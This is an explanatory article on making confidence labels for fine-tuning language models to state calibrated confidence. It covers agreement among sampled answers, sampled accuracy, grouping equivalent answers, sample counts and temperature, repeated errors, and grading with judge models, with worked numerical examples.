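# Making confidence labels for fine-tuning language models from sampled agreement and measured correctness

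## What a confidence label is and what it measures

Verbalized confidence is a probability, or a level of certainty, that a language model writes out in its reply. For example, a model might reply that the capital of Australia is Canberra and add "95% confident" or "high confidence". Because the label is ordinary text, a user can get it without seeing the model's internal probabilities or requesting a second reply. Words can stand in for numbers if someone defines what they mean. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for instance, defines "Almost certain" as a probability from 0.9 to 1.0 and "Chances are slight" as 0.2 to 0.3.

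Without special training, language models are bad at stating their confidence accurately. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten responses per question from three open models. They found that fewer than 5% of the responses carried a confidence below 0.5, and that wrong answers got the same few high numbers as right ones.

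One remedy is to train the model further on examples with better confidence numbers. Someone has to decide what number each example should contain, and that number is the example's confidence label.

### The training example

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on example replies by raising the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in them. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) built each example from a question ("What is 952 − 55?"), the model GPT-3's answer ("897") and a confidence ("61%"). The question and answer were the input, and the confidence was the text the model learned to produce.

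The format of a confidence label varies between papers. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) put the answer and the number into one sentence, "The answer is [x] and my confidence score is [ĉ]", and train on that reply. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) has the model reason, answer and then pick a score from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and trains only on the score.

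For a target text with tokens y₁ to yₙ after an input x, the loss that SFT reduces is

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the label is "30%" and the model currently gives that text a probability of 0.05, the loss on it is −ln 0.05, about 3.0. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. The loss is the same whether or not 30% was a sensible estimate, so training can lower it just as well with bad labels as with good ones, and the way people make the labels matters a lot.

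Many labels start from sampled answers, several answers to one question that the researcher draws at random from the model's output distribution. At each step of writing, the model computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the person running the model sets. Suppose a question has three possible one-token answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The spread among sampled answers therefore depends partly on the temperature, so the same model can appear more or less certain about the same question. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it returns A every time. Lin and colleagues used greedy answers, while Steyvers and colleagues sampled ten answers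 per question at a temperature of 1.

### Scoring the confidence a model states

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence:

Pr(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p

About eighty of every hundred answers labeled 80% confident should be right. Real models deviate from this to varying degrees, and three measures of how well they do are common. To illustrate all three, suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 0.9 confidence on five of them and gets three right, and it states 0.5 on the other five and gets two right.

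Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here that makes 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.20. Lower is better.

The Brier score works answer by answer. With c for the stated confidence and z for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is the mean squared difference:

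Brier = (1/N) Σⱼ (cⱼ − zⱼ)²

The three right answers labeled 0.9 score 0.01 each, the two wrong answers labeled 0.9 score 0.81 each, and all five answers labeled 0.5 score 0.25 each. The mean score is 0.29, and again lower is better.

AUROC measures discrimination, meaning how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half by the usual convention:

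AUROC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) / all right–wrong pairs

Pairing each of five correct answers with each of five incorrect ones gives 25 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence label in nine pairs, and the labels are tied in twelve. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25, or 0.60. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

None of these measures is enough on its own. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model can get an ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. In the ten-question case, the model would give a confidence of 0.5 each time. ECE would fall to 0 and the Brier score would improve from 0.29 to 0.25, but AUROC would be 0.5 because the labels would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

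Suppose instead that someone replaces the model's 0.9 with 0.6 and its 0.5 with 0.4. ECE is 0 again and the Brier score drops to 0.24, but AUROC stays at 0.60 because the order of the answers has not changed. Changing the numbers without changing the ranking can repair calibration but cannot improve discrimination.

The Brier score has one more property that matters for labels. If an answer's true chance of being right is p and the model states c, the expected score is

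p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term does not depend on the stated confidence c. The second is smallest when c equals p, so the best confidence to state is an honest probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. It also follows that a perfectly calibrated model can still have a Brier score above zero, as Lin and colleagues note.

Steyvers and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured an ECE of 0.75 and an AUROC of 0.53. After fine-tuning on confidence labels, the model had an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.76. They deliberately favoured questions on which the model's sampled answers disagreed, so the results before fine-tuning are probably worse than a user would have seen in practice.

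### Why someone has to make the labels

The ideal label would be p, the model's true chance of being right, but p can't be observed directly. An answer key shows only whether a given answer is right, so Wang and colleagues estimate p from 50 responses to each question. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the labels in common use as proxies for p and find a fault with each kind: accuracy over a group of questions treats the questions as equivalent, sampling takes computation and adds noise, and another model's judgment introduces that model's bias.

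People are poorly placed to write confidence labels for a model because they don't know what it knows. Lin and colleagues observe that GPT-3 outscored most humans on a computer security quiz but did much worse than humans would on multiplication problems like 2 × 3 × 7. A person's sense of which questions are hard would have been wrong in both cases. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a related problem in a talk reported by The Decoder. If the training data give the correct title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, but the model has never come across the film, the example teaches it to answer questions it can't answer. The people writing such data usually can't tell whether the model already knows the answer.

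The forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes the general point that a model becomes overconfident when it imitates someone better informed, because it copies that person's certainty without the knowledge behind it, and underconfident when it imitates someone less informed. Human preferences also play a part. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces much of models' overconfidence to annotators who were biased against expressions of uncertainty when they compared replies.

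A confidence label pooled from several annotators still measures only how much they agree with each other. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (2023) proposes turning six votes, four for and two against, into a label of 67%, but cautions that models need not share human confidence.

SFT needs a written confidence as its target, and a record of whether an answer was right or wrong doesn't include one. Writing "100%" after every right answer and "0%" after every wrong one would give the model no examples of intermediate confidence, such as 30%.

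Lin and colleagues knew it would be more principled to reward the model according to a proper scoring rule. That required reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a confidence, receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and shifts towards what earns more reward. They chose supervised learning because it was easier to run through OpenAI's interface and was an interesting test of whether the skill would carry over to new kinds of question. In a parallel setup, they had the model mark its own answer "True" or "False". The outcome there is the target word, so ordinary training on outcomes works. An outcome doesn't supply a percentage such as "61%", so for written confidence they used GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question as the label, which they call a "proxy objective" in their slides. ConfTuner has since shown that a model can learn written confidence from right-or-wrong outcomes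 without reinforcement learning, though it needs a special loss.

### One question, ten sampled answers

Suppose a question has one correct answer, B, and ten samples from the model give A six times, B three times and C once. At least four different numbers could go into the training example as the confidence label.

The agreement score is the share of samples that have the same meaning as the modal (most common) answer. Here the modal answer is A and the score is 0.6. Computing the score doesn't require an answer key. It measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, so it can be high even when that answer is wrong.

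Sampled accuracy is the share of samples that are correct, here 0.3. It estimates the chance that another sample from the model would be correct. If A had been the correct answer, sampled accuracy and the agreement score would both have been 0.6. The two differ exactly when the most common answer is wrong. The difference is largest when all ten samples give the same wrong answer, which makes the agreement score 1 and sampled accuracy 0.

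The correctness of the modal answer is 0, because A is wrong. This label describes a single answer, and it is hard to predict because the model would have to recognise that this particular answer is false when its own samples favour A two to one over B.

A factual calibration step might replace 0.6 with 0.35. The researcher takes questions with known answers that were not used in training, selects those where the modal answer also appeared in six of ten samples, and finds that it was correct 35% of the time. That figure is invented for this example, but Steyvers and colleagues give a similar one for MMLU-PRO, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, where an agreement score of 0.8 might correspond to an accuracy of only 0.35.

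An answer that the researcher knows to be wrong can still carry a 35% label, because the label describes all the questions on which the model is this divided, and 0.35 is calibrated over that whole class. Stating 0.6 on all of them would add (0.6 − 0.35)², or about 0.06, to the average Brier score. The number can also be converted to a phrase. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) sorts calibrated confidences into bins and writes each bin as one of five levels from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". With five equal bins, 0.35 would become "low confidence".

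A label can also combine measures. Wang and colleagues average a question's sampled accuracy with the correctness of the answer in the training example (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With equal weights, an example with the wrong answer A gets (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15, and one with the right answer B gets (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65. These targets still average 0.3 over all ten samples, but right answers get higher targets than wrong ones.

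A model's samples are often less mixed between right and wrong on real questions than on this one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) took ten samples from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, for each of 2,000 questions. On 84.6% of the questions, either all ten were correct or none were. The choice of label matters most on the other questions and on those where the model repeats the same error every time.

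In the table below, a judge model is a language model that decides whether an answer is correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer.

| Label | In the example | What it estimates | Answer key? | Many samples per question? | Judge model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | 0.6 | How often the model repeats its most common answer | No | Yes | No, though a model may have to group differently worded answers |
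| Sampled accuracy | 0.3 | Chance that a fresh answer to this question is right | Yes | Yes | For open-ended answers |
| Correctness of the modal answer | 0 | Whether that one answer is right | Yes | Yes, to find the modal answer | For open-ended answers |
| Agreement after factual calibration | 0.35 | How often the modal answer is right at this level of agreement | Yes, for the held-out questions | Yes | For open-ended answers |
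| Accuracy over a group of questions | Needs more questions | Chance of a right answer on questions of this type | Yes | No, one answer to each of many questions | For open-ended answers |
| Sampled accuracy mixed with the answer's own outcome | 0.15 for A, 0.65 for B | The question's difficulty, shifted towards whether this answer is right | Yes | Yes | For open-ended answers |
| Judge model's verdict without a reference answer | Depends on the judge | Another model's opinion of the answer | No | No | Yes |

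## Sampling answers and measuring how far they agree

Measuring an agreement score takes four steps:

1. Put the same question to the model N times, each time in a fresh conversation and at the same temperature.
2. Take the final answer out of each reply and drop the reasoning and wording around it.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Count the answers in each group and divide by N.

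Steyvers and colleagues keep only the most common answer and its share, and use that answer in the training example. *Uncertainty Distillation* records a share for every distinct answer. For the ten samples in the earlier example, the first method stores one pair (A with 0.6) and the second stores three (A with 0.6, B with 0.3, C with 0.1). The extra pairs allow the researcher to also train on the less common answers and attach low confidence to them.

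The second step is easier if the prompt fixes a format. *Uncertainty Distillation* prompts the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its final answer inside another, then uses a short program to strip punctuation and make capitalization consistent. Steyvers and colleagues restricted answers to a letter, a whole number or a short phrase, depending on the kind of question. They still had to drop five of the GSM8K mathematics problems because they couldn't extract the answer automatically.

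Some replies give no answer, only "I don't know" or something similar. *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counts these as a third category beside right and wrong answers, while *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes them. This choice can greatly change the measured agreement. If six of ten replies give no answer and the other four name the same city, the city's share is 0.4 when all ten replies are counted and 1.0 when the six are removed.

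### Deciding which answers are the same

Multiple-choice letters and whole numbers either match or they don't. Free text is harder. One of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers, asks in which English county Henry I was born, and the reference answer is Yorkshire. Suppose ten samples give "Yorkshire" three times, "yorkshire." once, "Yorkshire, England" once, "North Yorkshire" twice and "Hampshire" three times. The agreement score then depends on the rule for grouping:

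| Rule for grouping | Answers in the largest group | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 3 (a tie between "Yorkshire" and "Hampshire") | 0.3 |
| Identical text after removing capitals and punctuation | 4 | 0.4 |
| Each answer implies the other | 5 | 0.5 |
| Close enough in meaning for this question | 7 | 0.7 |

The third rule, mutual entailment, treats two answers as the same only if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "He was born in North Yorkshire" entails "he was born in Yorkshire", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the rule treats them as different answers. Following earlier work by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, Tan and colleagues use a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another. They compare all 120 pairs among sixteen answers, each in both directions.

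A general language model might apply the fourth rule when asked to sort answers into groups. Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-4.1 do this for TriviaQA, and used direct matching for their multiple-choice and numeric questions. In support they cite Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), who had people and GPT-4 judge entailment between generated answers from three question sets. GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time on average, as often as two people agreed with each other. At that rate, two judges still disagree on about one judgment in eight, and grouping ten answers can take many judgments.

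Wrongly splitting a group lowers the agreement score if it divides the most common answer, and wrongly merging groups can raise it. Splitting can also change which answer is most common. If six of ten samples answer Yorkshire in three different wordings, two of each, and the other four answer "Hampshire", exact matching makes Hampshire the most common answer with a score of 0.4, when it should be Yorkshire with 0.6. A method that trains on the most common answer would then put both the wrong answer and the wrong confidence into the training example.

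Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge that grouping errors can affect their labels. They are not very worried, because fine-tuning had similar effects on the question sets that needed no grouping, and because each label is an average over all questions with the same score, which dilutes isolated errors. Averaging wouldn't remove a systematic error, such as when a model always groups a county with its subdivisions. A later correction against an answer key can offset such an error only if the error affects all questions with the same score in the same way.

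### How SaySelf built labels from clusters

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method for turning clusters of replies into written confidence. They took 90,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining several facts to answer each question, and sampled 100 replies to each at a temperature of 1.2. They used a text embedding model to convert each reply, including its reasoning, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and put replies with a similarity of at least 0.9 in the same cluster. They then picked one reply at random from each cluster and checked whether it contained the reference answer.

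The label came from the size S of the correct reply's cluster:

c = round(10 · S / N)

A correct cluster of 63 replies out of 100 gives a confidence of 6. The paper describes the scale as running from 1 to 10, but the formula gives 0 for a cluster of four or fewer. They dropped questions with no correct cluster so as not to train the model on wrong answers. GPT-4 compared the replies from different clusters and wrote a short first-person explanation of why the model was uncertain. The training example contained the answer, this explanation and the confidence.

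Although *SaySelf* starts by clustering, its label is closer to sampled accuracy than to the agreement score, because it uses the size of the correct cluster even when a wrong one is larger. The label can fall below sampled accuracy because the embeddings also cover the reasoning, so correct replies with different reasoning may land in separate clusters. If 100 replies include two correct clusters of 40 and 30, the formula uses only one of them and gives 4 or 3 out of 10, while sampled accuracy is 0.7.

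Dropping the questions with no correct reply has a larger effect. Every remaining example pairs a correct answer with some confidence, so no example trains the model to attach low confidence to a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning made stated confidence too uniform, with rather low values on right answers and rather high ones on wrong answers. They attributed this to supervised fine-tuning in general and added a reinforcement learning stage to correct it, but the selection of examples may also have contributed.

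### How many samples are enough

The number of samples varies widely between papers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, draw three extra answers per question. Steyvers and colleagues draw ten, as do Li, He and colleagues. *Uncertainty Distillation* uses 100 for two multiple-choice sets and 1,000 for a collection of short-answer tasks.

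If the model gives a particular answer with true probability p, the share of that answer among N independent samples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / N)

If a model gives an answer with probability p = 0.6, the share measured from ten samples has a standard error of 0.155. The answer appears five, six or seven times on two-thirds of such questions. On the other third, its measured share is 0.4 or lower, or 0.8 or higher. With 100 samples, the standard error falls to 0.049. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

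A second problem with the modal share is that it is biased upwards. The score comes from whichever answer happens to be most frequent in the samples, so chance raises it on average. If a model is evenly divided between two answers, ten samples will split five to five only about a quarter of the time, and the modal share will average 0.62 although each answer's true share is 0.5. The bias grows with the number of options. If a model guesses at random among ten, each has a true share of 0.1, but the modal share over ten samples averages 0.27. Most questions in MMLU-PRO have ten options, so this case is realistic for hard questions there.

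| Samples per question | Standard error at a true share of 0.6 | Average modal share when two answers are equally likely | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.283 | 0.75 | Meyer and colleagues |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.62 | Steyvers and colleagues; Li, He and colleagues |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.54 | *SaySelf*; *Uncertainty Distillation* |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.51 | *Uncertainty Distillation* |

The sampled share of an answer chosen in advance has no such bias. Recording every distinct answer therefore helps, but some bias remains because only answers that appear in the samples are recorded. If an answer with a true share of 0.01 appears once in ten samples, its recorded share is 0.1, which is ten times too high.

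A score of 1 is also easier to reach by chance when there are few samples. An answer that the model gives with probability 0.8 appears in all of three samples 51% of the time and in all of ten samples 11% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues found that scores of 1 were disproportionately common in their data and overstated accuracy. Chance explains only part of this excess, since the model really does give many of those answers almost every time.

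*Uncertainty Distillation* reports that on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, discrimination is noticeably worse with too few samples and levels off as the number of samples grows. The paper uses 1,000 samples for its small models because any gains beyond that were expected to be marginal.

### Temperature

Temperature changes how often each answer is sampled, and it changes the chance that all the samples agree much more. For example, a question might have two possible one-token answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. The first answer's probability rises to 0.94 at the temperature of 0.5 that Tan and colleagues use, and falls to 0.76 at the 1.2 used in *SaySelf*. The chance that fifteen samples all give the first answer is 3.5% at a temperature of 1 and 40% at 0.5.

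Scores from different temperatures don't belong in the same training set without a correction. Researchers can't always choose the temperature. Meyer and colleagues sampled DeepSeek Flash at 0.8, but the interface for Claude Sonnet 5 rejected any explicit setting, so they had to use the provider's default. Their agreement scores for the two models are therefore not strictly comparable.

### What sampling costs

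*Uncertainty Distillation* sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions from SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations, for a total of two million answers per model. It reports 350 hours of sampling on A100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Fine-tuning either of the two larger models took six chip-hours (three hours on two such chips), so making the labels took far more computation than training on them. If sampling time is proportional to the number of samples, ten samples per question would have taken about 35 hours.

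The compute needed for sampling depends on the size of the model and the length of its answers as well as the number of samples. The short-answer tasks in the same paper used 1,000 samples per question, and drawing them took only 45 A100 hours. The models were much smaller and the answers were at most two words long, whereas the SocialIQA prompt called for reasoning before each answer. Even ten samples can take a lot of compute if the model writes long chains of reasoning.

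The argument for sampling answers to make the labels is that it only has to be done once. After fine-tuning, the model states its confidence in a single reply, while a system that measures agreement for each user's question has to sample every time. *Uncertainty Distillation* compared its models with one such method, which needed 20 samples per question. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* that this takes too much computation where replies must come quickly. They also sample in advance, but they train a separate small model to predict how much the language model's answers would vary in meaning, before it starts its answer. On TriviaQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the small model's predictions were competitive with actual sampling at identifying likely errors.

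### Errors the model repeats every time

Drawing more samples will not expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Tan and colleagues call a mistake a self-consistent error when the model's greedy answer is wrong and fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. A confidence label taken directly from the agreement score would train the model to state full confidence in the wrong answer.

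They counted such errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a science question set, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors make up a larger share of larger models' errors. The low temperature inflates the count somewhat, since some of these answers would have varied at a temperature of 1.

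Tan and colleagues also tested how well different signals separate wrong answers from right ones. One was semantic entropy, which measures how widely samples spread over groups of meaning:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of samples in group k, and H is zero when all samples fall into one group. The AUROC of H was between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, depending on the model and question set. On self-consistent errors it was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is around chance or worse. This low score follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, because the researchers selected wrong answers whose samples all agreed and compared them with right answers whose samples sometimes disagreed a little.

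Tan and colleagues tested a signal that doesn't use agreement by training probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether an answer was wrong. When training and test questions came from the same set, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones. So a model's activations carry some information about mistakes that the model repeats consistently. Training on labels made with an answer key might teach the model to use that information, but training on raw agreement scores can't, because repeated errors and reliably correct answers get the same score.

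In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues found repeated errors in newer models. They put 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and excluded one with a disputed answer. DeepSeek Flash got nine of the remaining 99 wrong, and on four of those all three extra samples repeated the error. Sonnet 5 got eight wrong, and the same happened on two of those. These counts are so small that the 95% interval for four of nine runs from about 14% to 79%, and three samples are a weak test of consistency. The study supports the claim that repeated errors still occur in current models, but it doesn't establish how common they are.

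In the same study, the confidence that the two models stated without any special training had an AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with the three extra samples had an AUROC of only 0.765 and 0.790. If larger studies find the same, training on agreement labels could make models like these worse at ranking their answers. The comparison puts agreement at a disadvantage, though, because three samples allow only four different scores, which produces many ties. Meyer and colleagues also matched answers by normalized text, a rule that had marked "Hazell" wrong when the reference answer was "James Hazell", so some samples that agreed in meaning probably counted as disagreeing.

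Sampled accuracy does register a repeated error, as a zero, but it gives the same zero to a model that produces a different wrong answer each time. Li, He and colleagues therefore sort imperfect results into four kinds. A question is "wrong" if no sample is correct and "flawed" if some are, and in both cases the errors are "stable" if they concentrate on one answer and "dispersed" if they scatter. They combine these features into a score called CogConf. With s for sampled accuracy, a for the share of refusals and H for the entropy of the errors, the score is

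0.25 · (1 − a) · (1 − H / ln N) if s = 0

s + 0.25 · (1 − s) · H / ln N if s > 0

In the second case, refusals are counted in H as one more group of errors. The table below shows the formula's results for four invented sets of ten samples without refusals.

| Kind | Ten samples | Sampled accuracy | Agreement score | CogConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stably wrong | One wrong answer ten times | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
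| Dispersed wrong | Five wrong answers twice each | 0 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Stably flawed | The right answer four times, one wrong answer six times | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Dispersed flawed | The right answer four times, six wrong answers once each | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

The adjustment for flawed questions makes sense for calibration. The most common answer is right in the last row and wrong in the row above it, so higher confidence in the last row suits a model that gives its most common answer. The adjustment for wrong questions is harder to defend. It raises confidence most where the model repeats one wrong answer, because Li, He and colleagues want the score to reflect how consistently the model gives the same answer. This would mislead a user who reads the score as the chance that the answer is right.

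CogConf served as a target for reinforcement learning, not as text for supervised fine-tuning. On questions like those in training, Llama-3-8B reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.075, compared with 0.102 when sampled accuracy was the target, and Mistral-7B reached 0.078, compared with 0.148. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the formula's two halves, so the gain may come entirely from the flawed questions.

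A second model can expose some repeated errors when there is no answer key. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. A researcher could use disagreement between two models to flag suspicious scores of 1 before they become labels, though the second model may be the one that is wrong.

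## Grading open-ended answers with a judge model

Measuring sampled accuracy, or correcting an agreement score against an answer key, requires deciding which answers are correct. A short program can do this if every question has one right answer in a fixed form, as in the tasks that *Uncertainty Distillation* uses for its smaller models.

String matching can reject correct open-ended answers and accept wrong ones. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, point out that exact matching rejects "NYC" when the reference answer is "New York City". A looser rule that accepts any reply containing the reference answer also accepts replies that list several wrong answers alongside the right one. One of their examples asks what it's called when you move quickly by foot. The reference answer is "run", so the looser rule would accept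 "A bank run".

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured both kinds of failure on 141 answers that human annotators had also graded. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The looser rule rejected only 19 right answers but accepted two wrong ones.

False rejections matter most for strong models, because they make few real errors. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 that string matching had marked wrong. DeepSeek Flash had 14 apparent errors on 100 questions, but four of those answers were right and a fifth was for the question with a disputed answer. The check raised DeepSeek Flash's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 and Sonnet 5's from 0.88 to 0.919.

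### What the judge sees

A judge model usually gets the question, the reference answer and the answer to grade. Kapoor and colleagues present these in their prompt as a problem, the correct answer and a student's submission. They instruct the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to overlook small differences in formatting, to fail a student who gives two different answers, and to reply only yes or no. The judge needs the question because whether two answers are equivalent depends on context. Without the question, for example, the judge has no way to determine that "a bank run" is the wrong kind of run.

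Judge prompts differ in how they treat replies that are neither right nor wrong. The judge in *Grad Detect* (2026) labels each reply correct, incorrect or "did not answer", which covers refusals and replies that don't commit to an answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) also has a category for refusals, and a reply that adds a conflicting answer can't pass under its prompt for questions with a single answer. Without such a rule, a reply that lists every candidate would get a high confidence label.

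Prompts also differ on whether the judge may go beyond the reference answer. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) tells the judge to treat the reference answer as always correct and not to use outside knowledge to dispute it. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) lets the judge pass an answer based on world knowledge, but only sparingly. If the judge can't dispute the reference answer, the grades repeat any mistakes in it, but letting the judge use its own knowledge may introduce new ones.

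### Turning verdicts into labels

When the judge marks each answer right or wrong, the sampled accuracy is the share marked right. As with agreement, the result depends on how refusals are counted. Six right answers, three wrong answers and one refusal give 0.6 if the refusal counts as wrong and 0.67 if it is left out.

Some answers deserve partial credit. Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm, in which the judge fills in a fixed form and a program converts the entries into a score. These are the main scores:

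| Entry in the form | Score |
|---|---|
| No substantive answer | 0 |
| Several candidate answers | 0.25 |
| The answer matches the reference | 1 |
| No match, but retrieved evidence supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and retrieved evidence contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less specific than the reference, and the evidence doesn't settle it | 0.85 |
| Only some of the requested items, and the evidence doesn't settle it | 0.6 |

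A false statement about the exact point the question asks about multiplies the score by 0.25. The judge also estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and this estimate makes up a tenth of the final score.

The average of partial grades can differ from the probability that an answer is correct. Ten answers that each get 0.6 for covering some of the items have the same average as six correct answers and four wrong ones, but none of the ten is fully correct. Anyone who wants the label to mean "chance of a correct answer" has to choose a cutoff above which a partial grade counts as correct.

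For long answers, a judge can grade each claim separately. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five short, checkable claims about each of 20 people. Sonnet 5 then compared every claim with the person's Wikipedia article and marked it as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. After corrections by hand, the totals were 83 supported, five contradicted and 12 lacking evidence. The share of supported claims is 83% if the 12 are counted as errors and 94% if they are excluded. Counting them as errors would train the model to doubt true facts that Wikipedia omits.

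Sonnet 5 marked 20 claims as contradicted, and 15 of those verdicts were wrong. Meyer and colleagues didn't recheck the claims it marked as supported, so the number of false claims among them is unknown.

The share of supported claims in an answer describes its average claim, not the chance that the whole answer is free of errors. If each of five claims has a 90% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

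### Training on the grades themselves

A grade can also be the training target. Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets. In one version, the model reads a question and a proposed answer, then produces one of two tokens, which stand for "no" and "yes". The probability it gives the "yes" token is its confidence. The training set therefore needs no percentages, but the confidence isn't in the model's written reply, so reading it requires access to token probabilities.

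In one study, a thousand graded answers were enough to beat the baselines, which included prompting the model for its confidence. Penalizing drift from the original model's predictions cut average ECE across six models from 29.9% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5 graded the answers to open-ended questions, so calibration on those questions is measured against its grades, including any mistaken ones.

To choose a grader, Kapoor and colleagues had a Llama 2 model answer questions from five MMLU subjects without seeing the options, and some of the team graded the answers by hand. Accuracy measured by substring matching differed from the human figure by an average of 16.8 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for GPT-3.5 and 4.5 for GPT-4. The gap varied a lot by subject. GPT-4 was 1 point off in chemistry but 14.5 off in philosophy, and GPT-3.5 did worse than substring matching in anatomy and mathematics. Opposite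 errors also cancel in this comparison, so a judge that wrongly passes ten answers and wrongly fails ten others would have a gap of zero.

### How judge errors change measured accuracy

Two error rates describe a judge better than one gap does. Let f be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, and g the false-fail rate, the share of right answers that it fails. If a share p of the answers is right, the judge passes 1 − g of these, along with f of the remaining 1 − p. Measured accuracy is therefore

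m = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − f − g)

With f = 0.05 and g = 0.10, true accuracies of 0, 0.5 and 1 are measured as 0.05, 0.475 and 0.90. The measured and true values are equal only at p = f/(f + g), which is one third here. The judge overstates accuracy below that point and understates it above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with f = 0.3 and g = 0.1, where the judge overstates every accuracy below 0.75.

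Labels made with the first judge would train a model to state about 90% confidence on questions it always gets right. The formula keeps accuracies in the same order as long as f + g is below 1, so the judge's errors mainly harm calibration. This harm is easy to miss if the same judge grades the test answers, because the labels and the test then contain the same error and the model can look perfectly calibrated.

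Solving the formula for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (m − f) / (1 − f − g)

A measured accuracy of 0.475 becomes (0.475 − 0.05)/0.85, which is 0.5 again. To estimate f and g, people grade a set of answers that the judge has also graded.

The correction becomes unreliable when the denominator, known as Youden's J, is small. At J = 0, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about accuracy. When J is low but not zero, dividing by it magnifies every error in m, f and g. Suppose true accuracy is 0.5, and f and g are estimated from 100 right and 100 wrong answers graded by people. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the corrected accuracy has a standard error of about 0.02 if f = 0.05 and g = 0.10, and about 0.08 if both rates are 0.3.

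The correction also works badly for the accuracy on a single question. For the judge with f = 0.05 and g = 0.10, the formula gives 1.12 if the judge passes all ten samples and −0.06 if it passes none, and both values fall outside the possible range of 0 to 1.

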